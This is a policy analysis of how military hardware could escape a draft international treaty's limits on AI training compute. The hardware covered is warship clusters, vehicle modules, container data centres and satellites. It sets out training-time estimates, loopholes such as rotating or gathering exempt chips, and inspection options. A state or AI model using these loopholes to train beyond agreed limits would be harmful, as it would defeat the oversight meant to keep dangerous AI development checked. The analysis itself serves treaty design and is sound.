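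If the pattern from eight sites holds, dividing the work among 100 copies reduces the remaining output by a factor of about 2.5, leaving 40 percent of it. The chips also won't be available for training all the time, because some ships will be in repair or keeping radio silence, and all of them carry the chips for a military purpose. If the navy can spare half of the chips' time, multiplying 46, 40 and 50 percent gives about 9 percent, so the run would take roughly 80 days.

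Power would hardly matter, since sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, which is little for a warship. The main drawback for the navy would be doing without half of its shipboard AI for almost three months.

### Ten thousand vehicles

An army with 10,000 vehicles, each with a quarter of an H100-equivalent, has more computing capacity than the hundred ships, but that capacity would be much harder to use, mainly because each vehicle has so little memory. A Jetson Thor's 128 GB is only enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters. To use 10^24 FLOP on a model that small, the army would have to train it on about 21 trillion tokens, more than the 14.8 trillion used to train DeepSeek-V3. The result would be weaker than a larger model trained with the same computation.

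The army could instead divide a larger model among several vehicles, with each one holding some of the layers. The vehicles would then have to pass on intermediate results for every token, instead of exchanging updates occasionally. An 80-billion-parameter model typically passes about 8,000 numbers per token from one layer to the next. Ten vehicles sharing it could process some 5,000 tokens per second, so each would have to send around 660 megabits per second continuously.

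Pluralis Research has compressed this traffic up to a hundredfold, which would reduce it to about 7 megabits, and has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with volunteers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reviews this research and suggests that the work is further along than many researchers realise. Larger models also suit the method better, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation. Even so, a vehicle that lost its connection behind a hill would interrupt the other nine, unless another vehicle held the same layers.

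Suppose the army settles for the 8-billion-parameter model and can use each module for four hours a day. Training would then take 28 days instead of 4.7. Dividing the work among 10,000 copies is inefficient and would make the run about six times longer, or 168 days. If every vehicle had its own satellite terminal sending 30 megabits per second, an exchange would take about four minutes and the run about six months. If each vehicle instead had a 1-megabit-per-second share of a radio channel and could send only during those four hours, an exchange would take more than two hours and the run about two years.

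These figures still overstate what the vehicles could do. They assume that a Jetson reaches half of its theoretical output, even though its memory is much slower than an H100's. A module at full power also uses 130 watts, so a parked vehicle would have to plug in or drain its batteries. The sixfold loss is a guess, because no published training run has used anywhere near 10,000 separate copies of a model. An army that could hide any chips would do better to hide a few racks of H100s than to train a model on its vehicles.

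### How far a fleet is from the frontier

None of these fleets could match the largest civilian training runs. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take the hundred ships ten years with perfect links and no other duties, and more than a century at the estimated 9 percent of that speed.

Enough small sites could together train a frontier model. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated training on clusters too small for existing or proposed rules to cover. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its conference papers, the main result is that a developer could exceed 10^26 FLOP with under $4 billion of hardware in small clusters. Rahman considers the cost unappealing but not prohibitive for anyone determined to build frontier AI. The result extrapolates from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried.

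$4 billion would buy 8,000 exempt clusters of 16 H100s at the 2025 price of about $500,000 per cluster. The US Navy has about 300 ships, so a project of that size would need thousands of buildings bought or rented for the purpose, and exempting ships and aircraft would contribute very little.

MIRI argues that such a project would probably not stay secret, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites and somebody would be likely to report it. That is reasonable for a frontier-scale run, but much less reassuring for a run at the draft's own limit of 10^24 FLOP, which needs only about a hundred clusters. The agreement would allow a navy to own that many, and its crews would maintain them anyway, so neither the price nor the number of people involved would prevent a run of that size.

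A navy would have little reason to do this, however, because anyone can already download models that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. A secret run at the limit would produce a model no better than those unless the navy had better algorithms or data. The navy would gain more by improving an existing model.

### Adapting an existing model

Pre-training is training a new model from scratch, and post-training is any further training of the finished model. The draft's lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training. The hundred ships could reach that limit in under 18 hours if their computing power were combined perfectly, or in about a week at 10 percent of that speed.

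If a model fits in one ship's memory, that ship's exempt cluster could adapt it in 73 days, and linking ships would only save time. Only a smaller exemption or a check on how the chips are used would prevent this adaptation.

Memory limits which models a single ship could adapt. Training all the parameters of DeepSeek-V3 in the standard way takes about 10,700 GB, so nine ships would have to share each copy and send intermediate results to one another by satellite. A model with 80 billion parameters fits on one ship. But this restriction is loosening. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) describes how to divide published models among weak GPUs on slow links and compress both the changes to the model and the intermediate results. In the paper's tests, the adapted models performed at least as well as those trained without compression.

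### Field inference as training data

Most models that reason step by step before answering learned to do this through reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Generating attempts is inference, so chips that never update the model's parameters can do much of the computation. They only need to send back the text of each attempt and its score.

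This kind of training works very well over weak network connections. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computation as those that updated the model. They could keep working with a slightly outdated version of the model, which in such training is typically two to five updates old.

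The quality of the result is disputed. Kryś and colleagues cite a later comparison in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They don't know whether the scattered hardware or a more general problem with reinforcement learning caused this.

Sources also differ on how much of the work is inference. Kryś and colleagues say there can be a thousand forward passes (runs of the model to produce an output) for each update. Epoch AI says the basic ratio is the same as in pre-training, about one operation for generating to every two for updating. The two figures probably count different things. The model generates an attempt one token at a time, so a thousand tokens take a thousand small passes, while an update can process the whole attempt at once. Generating one token at a time also leaves a chip idle while data arrives from memory, so it takes many more chip-hours than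 the number of operations suggests.

A navy's ordinary use of AI at sea would mostly not supply this kind of data. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and nobody grades most summaries of intercepted messages. When a crew later confirms that a radar contact was a fishing boat, it produces a labelled example, which is useful for improving a radar model but not for teaching a general model to reason. A deployed ship may also keep the same approved model for months, but data from that model becomes less useful once the model in training has been updated a few times.

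Operators could use the ship's idle chips to generate attempts specifically for training. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, which a 30-megabit link sends in a hundredth of a second. Receiving a new version of a 32-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter would take 2.4 hours at the same speed, so the ship would fall behind if the developers updated the model every few minutes.

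The draft counts the operations in a training run but does not specify whether the run includes generating the attempts the model learns from. If generation is excluded, a state could perform just under 10^23 FLOP of updates in a declared data centre and four times as much generation on ships, the ratio in INTELLECT-2. The ships and the data centre would arguably be networked to perform work together, which would make the ships part of a covered cluster. Counting every operation done for the run, wherever it happens, would be simpler.

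### The ban on research

Better training methods would let smaller and more scattered groups of chips do the same work, so the draft would also restrict research on such methods. The restrictions would cover distributed or decentralised training methods that would enable the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the limits on training. A division of the Technical Body would decide which research could continue under monitoring and which had to stop. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

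Scher and colleagues argue that dangerous training is much harder to prevent when developers can do it on many small clusters in different places. Covenant-72B, *Decoupled DiLoCo* and *SPICE*, which all appeared in 2026, support this argument, since each removes some of the obstacles that made scattered chips useless for training. If this trend continued, the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would protect less each year, even if chips and models stayed the same.

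But a ban would come late. Epoch AI's review alone drew on more than 100 papers, and the basic methods are simple enough to explain in a paragraph. A state that wanted to train on its fleet could use what is already public. A ban might still help by stopping the remaining losses from shrinking, but it could not make slow links the reliable barrier they were before 2023.

The same research also has peaceful uses. *Decoupled DiLoCo* is mainly about keeping a large training run going when hardware fails, and Epoch AI notes that companies also want to reuse older chips. Kryś and colleagues add that scattered training could give more people a share in advanced AI and use private data that its owners will not send to a central developer. They take no position on whether decentralising AI is good overall.

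Some of these benefits would matter less under the draft. A thousand H100s in one building can complete the largest legal run in 12 days, so nobody would need to spread it over several power grids. Keeping data private would still be a reason to use the method. Hospitals could train a shared diagnostic model without pooling their patients' records, and the draft permits research on specific applications as long as it does not advance general abilities. A navy with secret sonar recordings has a similar reason to want the method.

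Restrictions on AI research would be hard to enforce on military systems. According to MIRI's summary, a separate paper by Scher covers more than 20 ways to check such restrictions, including international search warrants, reviews of training code and protection for whistleblowers. One suggestion is to use automated reviews that protect secrets and call in a human only when necessary. A navy would be reluctant to let even an automated reviewer read the code that runs on its warships. It also has an ordinary reason to study how servers on different ships can share work when some of them lose contact, and much of that engineering would be the same for running a model as for training one.

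## Portable container clusters

Ships that train one model together lose much of their time to the slow links between them. A container cluster avoids this because all its chips are in one box, usually the size of a standard shipping container. The box holds racks of AI servers, the cables and switches that connect them, storage, power equipment and cooling. Soldiers can bring it by lorry or aircraft, connect it to a generator or power line, and have the equivalent of one room of a data centre.

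The servers in a container can train large models as well as run them because they exchange data over cables that can carry 100 gigabits per second or more, whereas a vehicle's module has little memory and reaches other modules only by radio. A container can also exceed any exemption threshold meant for field equipment and still be movable. One server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips exceeds the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Eight such servers total 146 H100-equivalents, which also exceeds the more generous alternatives of 64 or 100.

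### The Army's supercomputer in a trailer

The US Army has considered portable supercomputers since the late 1990s, when it studied putting one in two tractor-trailers. In July 2019 it announced a $12 million contract for a supercomputer in a shipping container. *Huntsville Center program procures mobile, containerized supercomputer for Defense Department* (Farrow, 2019) described the machine as deployable to the tactical edge. The machine, named SCOUT (SuperComputing Outpost), went to the Army Research Laboratory in Maryland.

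The machine's main job was to run models on video from hundreds or thousands of drones. It also had to retrain them when an enemy found ways to disguise its targets. *SCOUT* (Barton, Kendall and Stack, 2025) explains that battlefield models go out of date within days or weeks and forces cannot wait for new versions from home. IBM therefore gave the machine 132 V100 chips for training and 512 smaller T4 chips for inference, in separate servers. At NVIDIA's published speeds, the training chips amount to 17 H100-equivalents and the whole machine to about 50, three times the draft's threshold.

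The laboratory used SCOUT and a smaller companion machine to train a face-recognition system on 300,000 people in two days. Earlier researchers had needed about three weeks for the same job because their software could use only one server. The laboratory's staff rewrote the software to use several servers at once.

But SCOUT never left its concrete pad. It needed about 250 kilowatts, twice what commercial containers then offered, and the extra equipment made it too heavy for standard trailers. After delivery, IBM told the laboratory that the inference servers could not travel in their racks, so for every move staff would have had to remove 128 servers, pack them separately and reinstall them. The site also had to be level to within an inch and away from radars and antennas, which is difficult to arrange at a command post.

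Barton and colleagues estimate that the container made up about 20 percent of SCOUT's value, and that the same money could have bought more training chips for a fixed data centre. SCOUT is only one prototype, so it does not prove that large containers cannot be moved. Barton and colleagues suggest that a successor might fit in a 40-foot container, or put its power and cooling equipment in separate boxes so that each stays under the weight limit.

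### Containers on sale in 2026

Three American companies dominate the recent announcements. Armada makes the Galleon family of containers and has partnered with the software company Palantir to sell one for combat zones. Anduril, a weapons maker, sells the Menace-I, a mobile command post with its own servers.

| Container | AI chips | Power | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT (2019) | 132 V100s and 512 T4s | About 250 kW | Army Research Laboratory; never moved |
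| Palantir and Armada's container (2026) | B300s, number not published | Not published | Deployment announced by the makers |
| Anduril Menace-I | GPUs in a larger version, number not published | Not published | Marines have moved one by helicopter; Anduril also claims use on Navy ships |
| Armada Cruiser (20 feet) and Triton (40 feet) | Buyer's choice, in three or five racks | Not published | A Galleon served on a US Navy warship in a 2025 exercise; model not stated |
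| Armada Leviathan | 576 GPUs, type not stated | 2.2 MW | No named military user |

Palantir and Armada presented the B300 container in July 2026. According to TechRadar's *Palantir debuts 'war' data center in a container* (2026), it can work without an outside connection, but no independent source has publicly confirmed its battlefield performance. In March, Palantir had published a reference design for systems with eight chips of the B300's generation, intended for both training and inference. If the container holds one such system, it has about 18 H100-equivalents.

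According to their press release of 1 October, Palantir and Armada also offer customers a way to keep training published models on their own data, inside containers that can be cut off from every outside network. This is post-training, which the MIRI draft caps at 10^23 FLOP. Cutting off a container protects the customer's secrets, but it would also prevent inspectors from monitoring the work remotely.

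Anduril's Menace-I is easier to move. *Menace-I Brings Petabyte-Scale Processing to the Warfighter at the Tactical Edge*, a company release on ASDNews, describes US Marines carrying one beneath a helicopter in August 2025. A month earlier, Anduril had delivered a larger version with GPUs and tens of thousands of CPU cores.

On 30 June 2026 Anduril and Amazon launched a version built around AWS Outposts, racks that Amazon installs on customers' premises. Military buyers can order it through the Pentagon's cloud marketplace, and suggested uses include AI on ships, according to DefenseScoop's *AWS, Anduril debut new tactical data center offering* (2026). ExecutiveBiz's *Anduril Selected as AWS Preferred Edge Provider for Defense* (2026) reports that it comes with one rack or several and that two people without special training can set it up in under ten minutes.

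Much of the evidence for military use comes from the sellers. Anduril is the source for the Menace-I's 50,000 hours of operation, its work on Navy ships and its use in planning F-35 flights. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Menace-I and Outposts have been independently tested in combat environments, but does not name the tester. Armada quotes Lieutenant Commander Timothy Schettino of the Navy's Fourth Fleet, but he says only that investment in edge computing is crucial to the fleet's mission and that the fleet is eager to test possible solutions. Edge Infrastructure Review's *Armada demonstrates real edge compute capability in contested maritime environments* (2025) reports that there were Galleons on land and aboard a warship during UNITAS 2025, a multinational naval exercise. Armada's chief executive said that the one at sea processed drone data and sent back only a summary.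 This processing is AI inference and might need only a few chips.

Eric Davis of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, questions whether forces need so much computing in the field. He told The Washington Times that the apparent need might come from inefficient methods. Anduril's Tom Keane agreed that models must become more efficient but still wants chips close to the data. If Davis is right, armies could do their work with containers small enough to be exempt.

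### One container training alone

Suppose a container holds eight servers with eight B300s each. NVIDIA's B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts, so eight servers need about 112 kilowatts, less than the 125 that commercial containers could supply in 2019. The table uses the same assumptions as before, except that SCOUT's times are twice those calculated from its H100-equivalents, because its V100s have no 8-bit training format.

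| Set-up | H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT's 132 training chips | 17 | Part of 250 kW | 14 days | 140 days | 3.8 years |
| One container with 8 B300s | 18 | 14 kW for servers | 6.4 days | 64 days | 21 months |
| One container with 64 B300s | 146 | 112 kW for servers | 19 hours | 8 days | 80 days |
| One Leviathan, if its GPUs are B300s | 1,310 | 2.2 MW in total | 2.1 hours | 21 hours | 9 days |
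| Ten containers with 64 B300s each | 1,456 | 1.1 MW for servers | 1.9 hours | 19 hours | 8 days |
| A hundred containers with 64 B300s each | 14,560 | 11 MW for servers | 12 minutes | 1.9 hours | 19 hours |

A 64-chip container has about 18,400 GB of memory, enough to train all the parameters of DeepSeek-V3. Nine ships with 16 H100s each would have to work together to do the same.

Electricity and heat removal, not space, limit the computing capacity of a portable container cluster. Supermicro sells a single liquid-cooled rack with 144 B300s. At 14 kilowatts per server, the rack would need about as much power as all of SCOUT while providing more than six times the computing capacity. Barton and colleagues note that an accelerator now draws about 1,000 watts, up from 300 when SCOUT was built, and they expect any successor to need water cooling.

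In the field, the electricity would come from diesel. With cooling, the 64-chip container might draw 150 kilowatts and burn roughly 1,000 litres a day. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 80 days and 80,000 litres, which is a lot for a unit that gets its fuel by convoy. The unit would also go nearly three months without the AI it had brought forward to analyse drone video or plan missions.

Both objections are weaker for post-training. Reaching the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP takes eight days and 8,000 litres, and an army could spare the container for that long in a quiet period. This would be even easier between deployments, when the container is idle at a home base with grid power. An army could therefore make good use of a lone container to adapt an existing model beyond the draft's limit, although it would be a poor way to secretly train a forbidden model from scratch.

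### Many containers in one place

A state planning a breakout could gather its containers on one site. They come with racks, cooling and power equipment installed, so the state could skip much of the work of building a data centre. It would still need level ground, a power supply and cables to connect the containers.

Companies already assemble large sites this way. Armada's Orion joins six modules into a 10-megawatt unit with 2,880 GPUs, and the design can scale to hundreds of megawatts, according to w.media's *Armada targets sovereign AI with 10 MW Orion debut*. If the GPUs were B300s, one Orion would reach 10^24 FLOP in under two days. Such equipment takes longer to set up than a field container. Armada claims that a Leviathan can be ready in weeks (Plautz 2025, *These data centers can ‘plug and play’ into power plants*). But Orion's modules are designed to fit together, and nobody has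 publicly shown that an army's mix of containers would do so as easily.

Networking is a small obstacle. The state could stockpile switches and fibre in advance, or use low-communication training over ordinary cables. At 10 gigabits per second, containers could exchange a full update to an 80-billion-parameter model in about a minute.

Electricity supply limits large clusters more than small ones. Ten containers would need perhaps 1.5 megawatts, including cooling, which a large base might be able to spare. A hundred would need 15 megawatts, but they would reach 10^24 FLOP in only 19 hours. A run of that size would use about 80,000 litres of generator fuel regardless of the number of containers, so a hundred-container cluster could run on its own generators and finish before the state's 24-hour deadline for admitting inspectors.

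A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have little value, since anyone can download comparable ones. Matching the largest training runs of 2025 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) within three months would take about 450 of the 64-chip containers or 50 Leviathans. Together, the Leviathans would draw 110 megawatts, and satellites could find them like any other large data centre.

A cluster of intermediate size is the greater danger. Ten containers could reach 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft's limit, in 80 days. They would total about 1,500 H100-equivalents, well below the 10,000 at which Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a site. From above, they would look like other containers on an army base. The army would lose the use of ten field units, but that might not matter in peacetime.

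Under the draft as written, a 64-chip container is a covered chip cluster and must be in a declared facility, so a state could not lawfully keep such containers in the field and then gather them. It would create a loophole if armed forces won an exemption for containers of any size as field equipment.

The existing threshold leaves a smaller gap because it exempts a container with four B300s. A hundred such containers together would have 910 H100-equivalents and could perform 10^24 FLOP in 13 days. The draft forbids gathering exempt chips into a covered cluster, but moving the containers together would take only a few cranes and lorries.

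### Is a container a facility?

The draft does not define "facility", so negotiators could treat a container either as a mobile facility or as equipment that an army has to keep inside a facility.

A container has many of the features that make a building easy to inspect, including walls, a door and a small number of openings for power and data cables. Anduril says the Menace-I has the power, connectivity and security "of a fixed facility". It also has American accreditation as a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, a secure room for highly classified intelligence, so security officials already apply the rules for such rooms to a movable container. Some containers become parts of ordinary data centres. Armada is supplying Leviathans to Fossefall, which will use them in AI sites in the Nordic countries.

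Military users would object to inspections and to a register of locations. Keane calls the Menace-I "a modern weapon system". Staff plan missions inside it, so an inspector who came to count chips might see the plans, and the accreditation exists to keep out people without clearance. The unit's location may also reveal where a headquarters is. Keane says that since Iran's strikes on data centres, customers have wanted several units that they can scatter. A register of the units' positions would undo much of the benefit of scattering them.

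These are good reasons to limit who may enter a container and who may know where it is. But the draft's rule depends on computing capacity, which they do not affect, so a container above the exemption threshold should still count as a facility. A Menace-I with one rack of ordinary processors has no AI chips to declare and can reasonably count as field equipment.

An army could easily keep a declared address up to date for the largest containers. SCOUT needed a crane and a prepared pad, and a Leviathan takes weeks to start, so the declared address of either could stay correct for months. The difficult case is a box with one or two B300 servers that a helicopter can carry. It is above the threshold, but its address might change every few days.

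As with ships, the choice of what counts as the facility also determines whether a move is a transfer that requires notice. If the base is the facility, every move is a transfer, and a unit that moves within hours could comply only by calling each move an emergency.

Parties are also supposed to avoid placing AI chips with unrelated computers, because mixed hardware makes it harder to verify what the chips are doing. The larger Menace-I fits this provision poorly in either case, because it puts GPUs and tens of thousands of processor cores in the same container. Scher and colleagues accept that separation is not strictly necessary, so negotiators could exempt containers from this requirement.

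### Rotation among sites

The draft's ban on rotating exempt chips to defeat monitoring, read literally, does not apply to containers above the threshold, which must be in declared facilities anyway. It implies that smaller containers may lawfully be moved unless the movement is meant to hide something.

Suppose an army has 100 exempt containers with four B300s each and sends ten at a time to a remote site for a week. The partly trained model stays in storage at the site, and each new group of containers continues the training. Each container is away for only one week in ten, which could pass for maintenance, but the site always has 91 H100-equivalents. If the changeovers are quick, that is enough to reach 10^23 FLOP in 13 days and 10^24 in about four months.

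The rule against gathering exempt chips already forbids this. The ban on rotation would help if inspectors found the pattern of movements but never caught ten containers together. Inspectors would still have to prove the purpose of the movements, as with ships that change their servers, and armies also move equipment to relieve tired units or avoid missiles. A move that hides a container from an enemy's satellites also hides it from satellites used to check the agreement.

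A rule based on distance would be easier to enforce, because inspectors would not have to prove intent. It could forbid exempt containers from stopping within a few kilometres of one another without notice. But it would cause constant problems at ports, airfields and repair depots, where containers gather for ordinary reasons.

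## AI chips on satellites

Inspectors can eventually reach a container that moves every few days, but they can't reach a satellite. A satellite in low orbit normally burns up in the atmosphere at the end of its life, so its AI chips never come back for inspection. Engadget's *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs are designed for Elon Musk's orbiting AI data* relays a report that SpaceX's recent $43 billion loan package uses AI chips as collateral, which lenders would also struggle to recover from orbit.

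The MIRI draft requires every declared facility to be open to physical inspection. On a plain reading, no satellite carrying a covered chip cluster could comply after launch. In two other respects, though, a satellite is easier to deal with than a destroyer. Its orbit is predictable and rivals can track it by radar, so declaring its position reveals little. Its owner also cannot add or swap chips in orbit without sending up another spacecraft, which others would see approaching.

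### Filtering images and running a data centre

An observation satellite collects more images than it can send down during its short passes over ground stations. As with drone video, a processor on board can reduce the amount of data to send. Hardwareluxx's *Kyber Galaxy* notes that ground stations could receive just the results or a few selected images. A module like those in drones and vehicles, with a fraction of an H100's capacity, can do much of this processing, and the draft would exempt such a module.

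Unlike an image processor on a satellite, an orbital data centre runs large models for customers on the ground. It uses solar power instead of the electricity grid, and most of its data need not come from space. Armed forces have an obvious reason to want the image processor, because it shortens the time between seeing a target and reporting it. They could also use an orbital data centre, but this would be reachback to a distant cloud, much like using a remote data centre on the ground.

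Hardware may blur this distinction. NVIDIA lists a small space computer, the Vera Rubin NVL4, alongside its full rack. NVIDIA rates an ordinary Rubin GPU at about 4,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the NVL4 has four of these, its total is roughly 16,000 trillion, about one percent above the draft's limit of 15,824 trillion. A single observation satellite with this computer would then be a covered cluster.

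### What is in orbit and what is planned

The American start-up Starcloud launched the first data-centre GPU into orbit in November 2025. According to Observer's *Starcloud CEO Philip Johnston on Putting the First A.I. Data Center* (2026), its 60-kilogram satellite carries an H100 and four other NVIDIA GPUs. The satellite trained NanoGPT, a small language model, on the works of Shakespeare. With NanoGPT's standard settings, such a run takes about 5 × 10^15 FLOP, one two-millionth of the amount a state would have to report under the draft. The training matters because it showed that the chip works in orbit.

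Starcloud is a civilian company that also does military work. Observer reports that it already processes data for military satellites and that its investors include In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies. Patria.cz's *Malý krok pro člověka, velký skok pro AI* ("A small step for man, a giant leap for AI") reports that Starcloud also runs models on images from the radar-satellite company Capella Space.

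China had started earlier with smaller processors. In May 2025 Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed research institute, and the company ADA Space launched the first 12 of a planned 2,800 satellites in the Three-Body Computing Constellation. They said each satellite could perform 744 trillion operations per second and that laser links between satellites could carry up to 100 gigabits per second. If the processing speed refers to non-sparse 8-bit operations, each satellite has about 0.4 H100-equivalents.

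Google launched its first prototype for Project Suncatcher on 1 October 2026. The satellite carries four of Google's TPUs but has only about one kilowatt of solar power, so it can run just one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes at a stretch, as The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026) explains. Google plans to launch two linked satellites in 2027, and its long-term design has 81 satellites flying within a kilometre of a central point, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space*.

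SpaceX's plan, called Starmind, is much larger. The company applied in January 2026 to operate up to a million satellites as data centres, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites in the United States, approved the application on 25 November. Six days later NVIDIA unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs designed with SpaceX for these satellites. The first launch is due in 2027, according to Wall's *The heart of Starmind* (2026).

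| Project | Status in December 2026 | Power per satellite | H100-equivalents per satellite | Satellites needed to exceed 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | In orbit; civilian, with military customers | Not stated | About 1 | 16 or 17 |
| Three-Body | First 12 launched; civilian developers | Not stated | Up to 0.4 | 43 or more |
| Suncatcher prototype | In orbit; civilian research | 1 kW | 3.7, a quarter usable at once | 5 |
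| Starcloud-3 | Planned; civilian | 200 kW | About 320, if it uses Rubin GPUs | 1 |
| Starmind | Licensed, none launched; civilian | 120 to 175 kW on average | 290 to 910, with one Kyber Galaxy | 1 |

No armed force runs any of these projects, and the list does not cover the processors on classified satellites. SpaceX already sells government versions of its Starlink communications satellites under the name Starshield, so a military version of Starmind would not be surprising.

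The licence is weak evidence that SpaceX will launch a million satellites. The company has until November 2033 to operate the first one. Its Starlink network had just over 11,000 satellites on the day of the approval, and Amazon questioned whether SpaceX could deploy the whole constellation, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). However, the size of the constellation hardly matters for the draft, because a single satellite would have at least 18 times the permitted capacity.

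### Power, heat and computing capacity

The estimate for Starmind is a range because the draft doesn't specify which number length to use. On 16-bit numbers, 72 Rubin GPUs have 72 × 4,000 ÷ 989, or about 290 H100-equivalents. On 4-bit numbers, each GPU performs about 50,000 trillion operations per second, which gives the rack about 910. Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* reports NVIDIA's claim that its space module delivers up to 25 times the AI compute of an H100. That is roughly the ratio of Rubin's 4-bit rate to the H100's 8-bit rate. On the draft's scale, the ratio would be between 4 and 13.

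Power limits how many of these chips a satellite can run. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026) derives a figure of 2.5 kilowatts per GPU from NVIDIA's design for a data centre on the ground, in which 100 megawatts supply 40,000 Rubin GPUs. At that ratio, the average of 120 kilowatts for computing that SpaceX's *Starmind* page gave in August 2026 is enough for 48 GPUs, and the 175 kilowatts in the reported licence terms is enough for 70. The later design can therefore run almost the whole rack continuously, compared with two thirds of it for the earlier one.

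SpaceX's panels produce 250 watts per square metre, according to Quartz (2026). At that rate, a satellite needs 700 square metres of panel to generate 175 kilowatts. It needs only 40 square metres for the 10 kilowatts that four Rubin GPUs would use, and four are enough to reach the exemption threshold.

Almost all of this electricity turns into heat, which the satellite has to radiate because there is no air or water to carry it away. The heat a surface radiates rises steeply with its temperature. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports that Starmind has 110 square metres of double-sided radiator, or 220 square metres of surface. To shed 175 kilowatts, each square metre would have to radiate about 800 watts, which requires a surface temperature of roughly 80 degrees Celsius, even ignoring heat from the Sun and the Earth. Engadget reports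 a larger radiator of 1,700 square feet (158 square metres). If both its sides radiate, 50 degrees would be enough, which is much better for the chips.

These calculations suggest that the design is physically possible, but they don't show that it will work. A Google chip has only been used in orbit at a much smaller scale. Suncatcher's radiators shed around 300 watts per square metre and the satellite has to pause every 15 minutes to cool down, according to Information Age's *Pings in space*.

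### Training in orbit

At the lower figure of 290 H100-equivalents, one Starmind satellite could reach the draft's limit on further training of existing models, 10^23 FLOP, in four days, and 10^24 FLOP in 40 days. Its memory, about 20,700 GB, could also hold everything needed to train all the parameters of DeepSeek-V3.

Radiation is a drawback because charged particles can flip a bit in a chip's memory without setting off an alarm. Google's tests on the ground suggested that these errors matter little for inference but more for training, where an error can spread into later steps. A state could save the model frequently and go back to an earlier copy after an error, though this would take some time. The total dose seems less worrying. BestMediaInfo's *Google outlines ‘Project Suncatcher’, a space-based AI data centre plan* reports that a TPU's memory began to show irregularities at a dose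 nearly three times what Google expects over five years.

Sources disagree about whether Starmind satellites could work together. Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026) predicts that their laser links will allow distributed computing, whereas The Vanguard USA relays a report that they would orbit too far apart to share processing effectively. Both could be right, because some kinds of work need much faster links than others. Google wants tens of terabits per second between its Suncatcher satellites, comparable to links inside a data centre, so they would fly 100 to 200 metres apart. Low-communication training needs far less bandwidth. At 100 gigabits per second, two satellites could exchange a full update to an 80-billion-parameter model in under seven seconds. A hundred Starmind satellites could match the largest training runs of 2025 in about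 200 days if their work combined perfectly.

The draft would count them as one cluster in any case, because their laser links would presumably exceed its limit of 25 gigabits per second. Read literally, that limit could also cover a small image processor whose satellite sends pictures to Earth through the same laser network. Negotiators would need to exclude links that only relay data.

### Inspection before launch

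Inspectors can examine the chips only before launch, when the satellite passes through a factory and a launch site, both fixed and easy to watch. SpaceX plans to build its AI satellites at one plant in Bastrop, Texas. Inspectors could record the serial numbers and seal the computer there, then check the seal before technicians close the rocket. Launches are planned long in advance, so the 14 days' notice the draft requires for a transfer would be no burden.

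A count of a satellite's AI chips before launch would stay valid for longer than a count on a ship, because a satellite has no crew who could change the servers. After launch, the owner also could not open any monitoring device that inspectors had fitted. But the owner can still send new software, so a satellite that inspectors approved for finding ships in images could start training a model the next day.

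A full constellation would also strain inspectors. Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, expects his satellites to last about five years. If Starmind's lasted as long, SpaceX would have to replace about 550 a day to keep a million in orbit. Inspectors would have to work on the production line and examine a random sample.

### What others can see from the ground

The Registration Convention of 1975 requires its members to give the United Nations the launch date, basic orbit and general function of each satellite. States usually describe the function of military satellites in very vague terms. Inspectors could use the register as a starting list and identify from it which state is responsible for each satellite, but it does not record what computers are on board.

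Licence applications for commercial satellites reveal more. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) made public the planned orbits, radio frequencies and laser links months before any launch. But US government satellites do not need an FCC licence, so no such document would exist for a classified satellite.

A satellite's size is harder to hide. A Starmind satellite would span at least 70 metres, and when it passed directly overhead at an altitude of 500 kilometres, it would look slightly larger than Mars does at its closest. Telescopes could photograph it and measure its solar panels, whose area limits the power it can generate. A state could launch more chips than the panels could run, but it could train AI only on the chips that had power.

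Telescopes might detect when the chips are busy. When the chips are idle, the radiators cool down and the solar panels get warmer, because they still absorb sunlight but deliver less electricity. In principle, a 3-metre telescope observing heat at a wavelength of 10 micrometres can separate features about 2 metres apart at that distance, enough to tell the radiators from the panels. However, it would see each satellite for only a few minutes at a time, and it could not distinguish training from heavy inference, which produces the same heat.

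Radio traffic would be the least useful evidence. Mathur's *Data centres in space* reports that Starmind would communicate by laser and that its licence allows radio for control signals only as a backup. A laser beam is so narrow that a listener outside it receives almost nothing. A satellite training a model by itself would have little to send anyway.

### A classified payload

If a state refuses to let foreign inspectors open a reconnaissance satellite before launch, the inspectors could not record the chips' serial numbers or install a monitoring device. Records from chip factories would still show that a rack of 72 GPUs was missing, but they might not show that four GPUs were missing, especially if the state had kept some undeclared chips from before the agreement.

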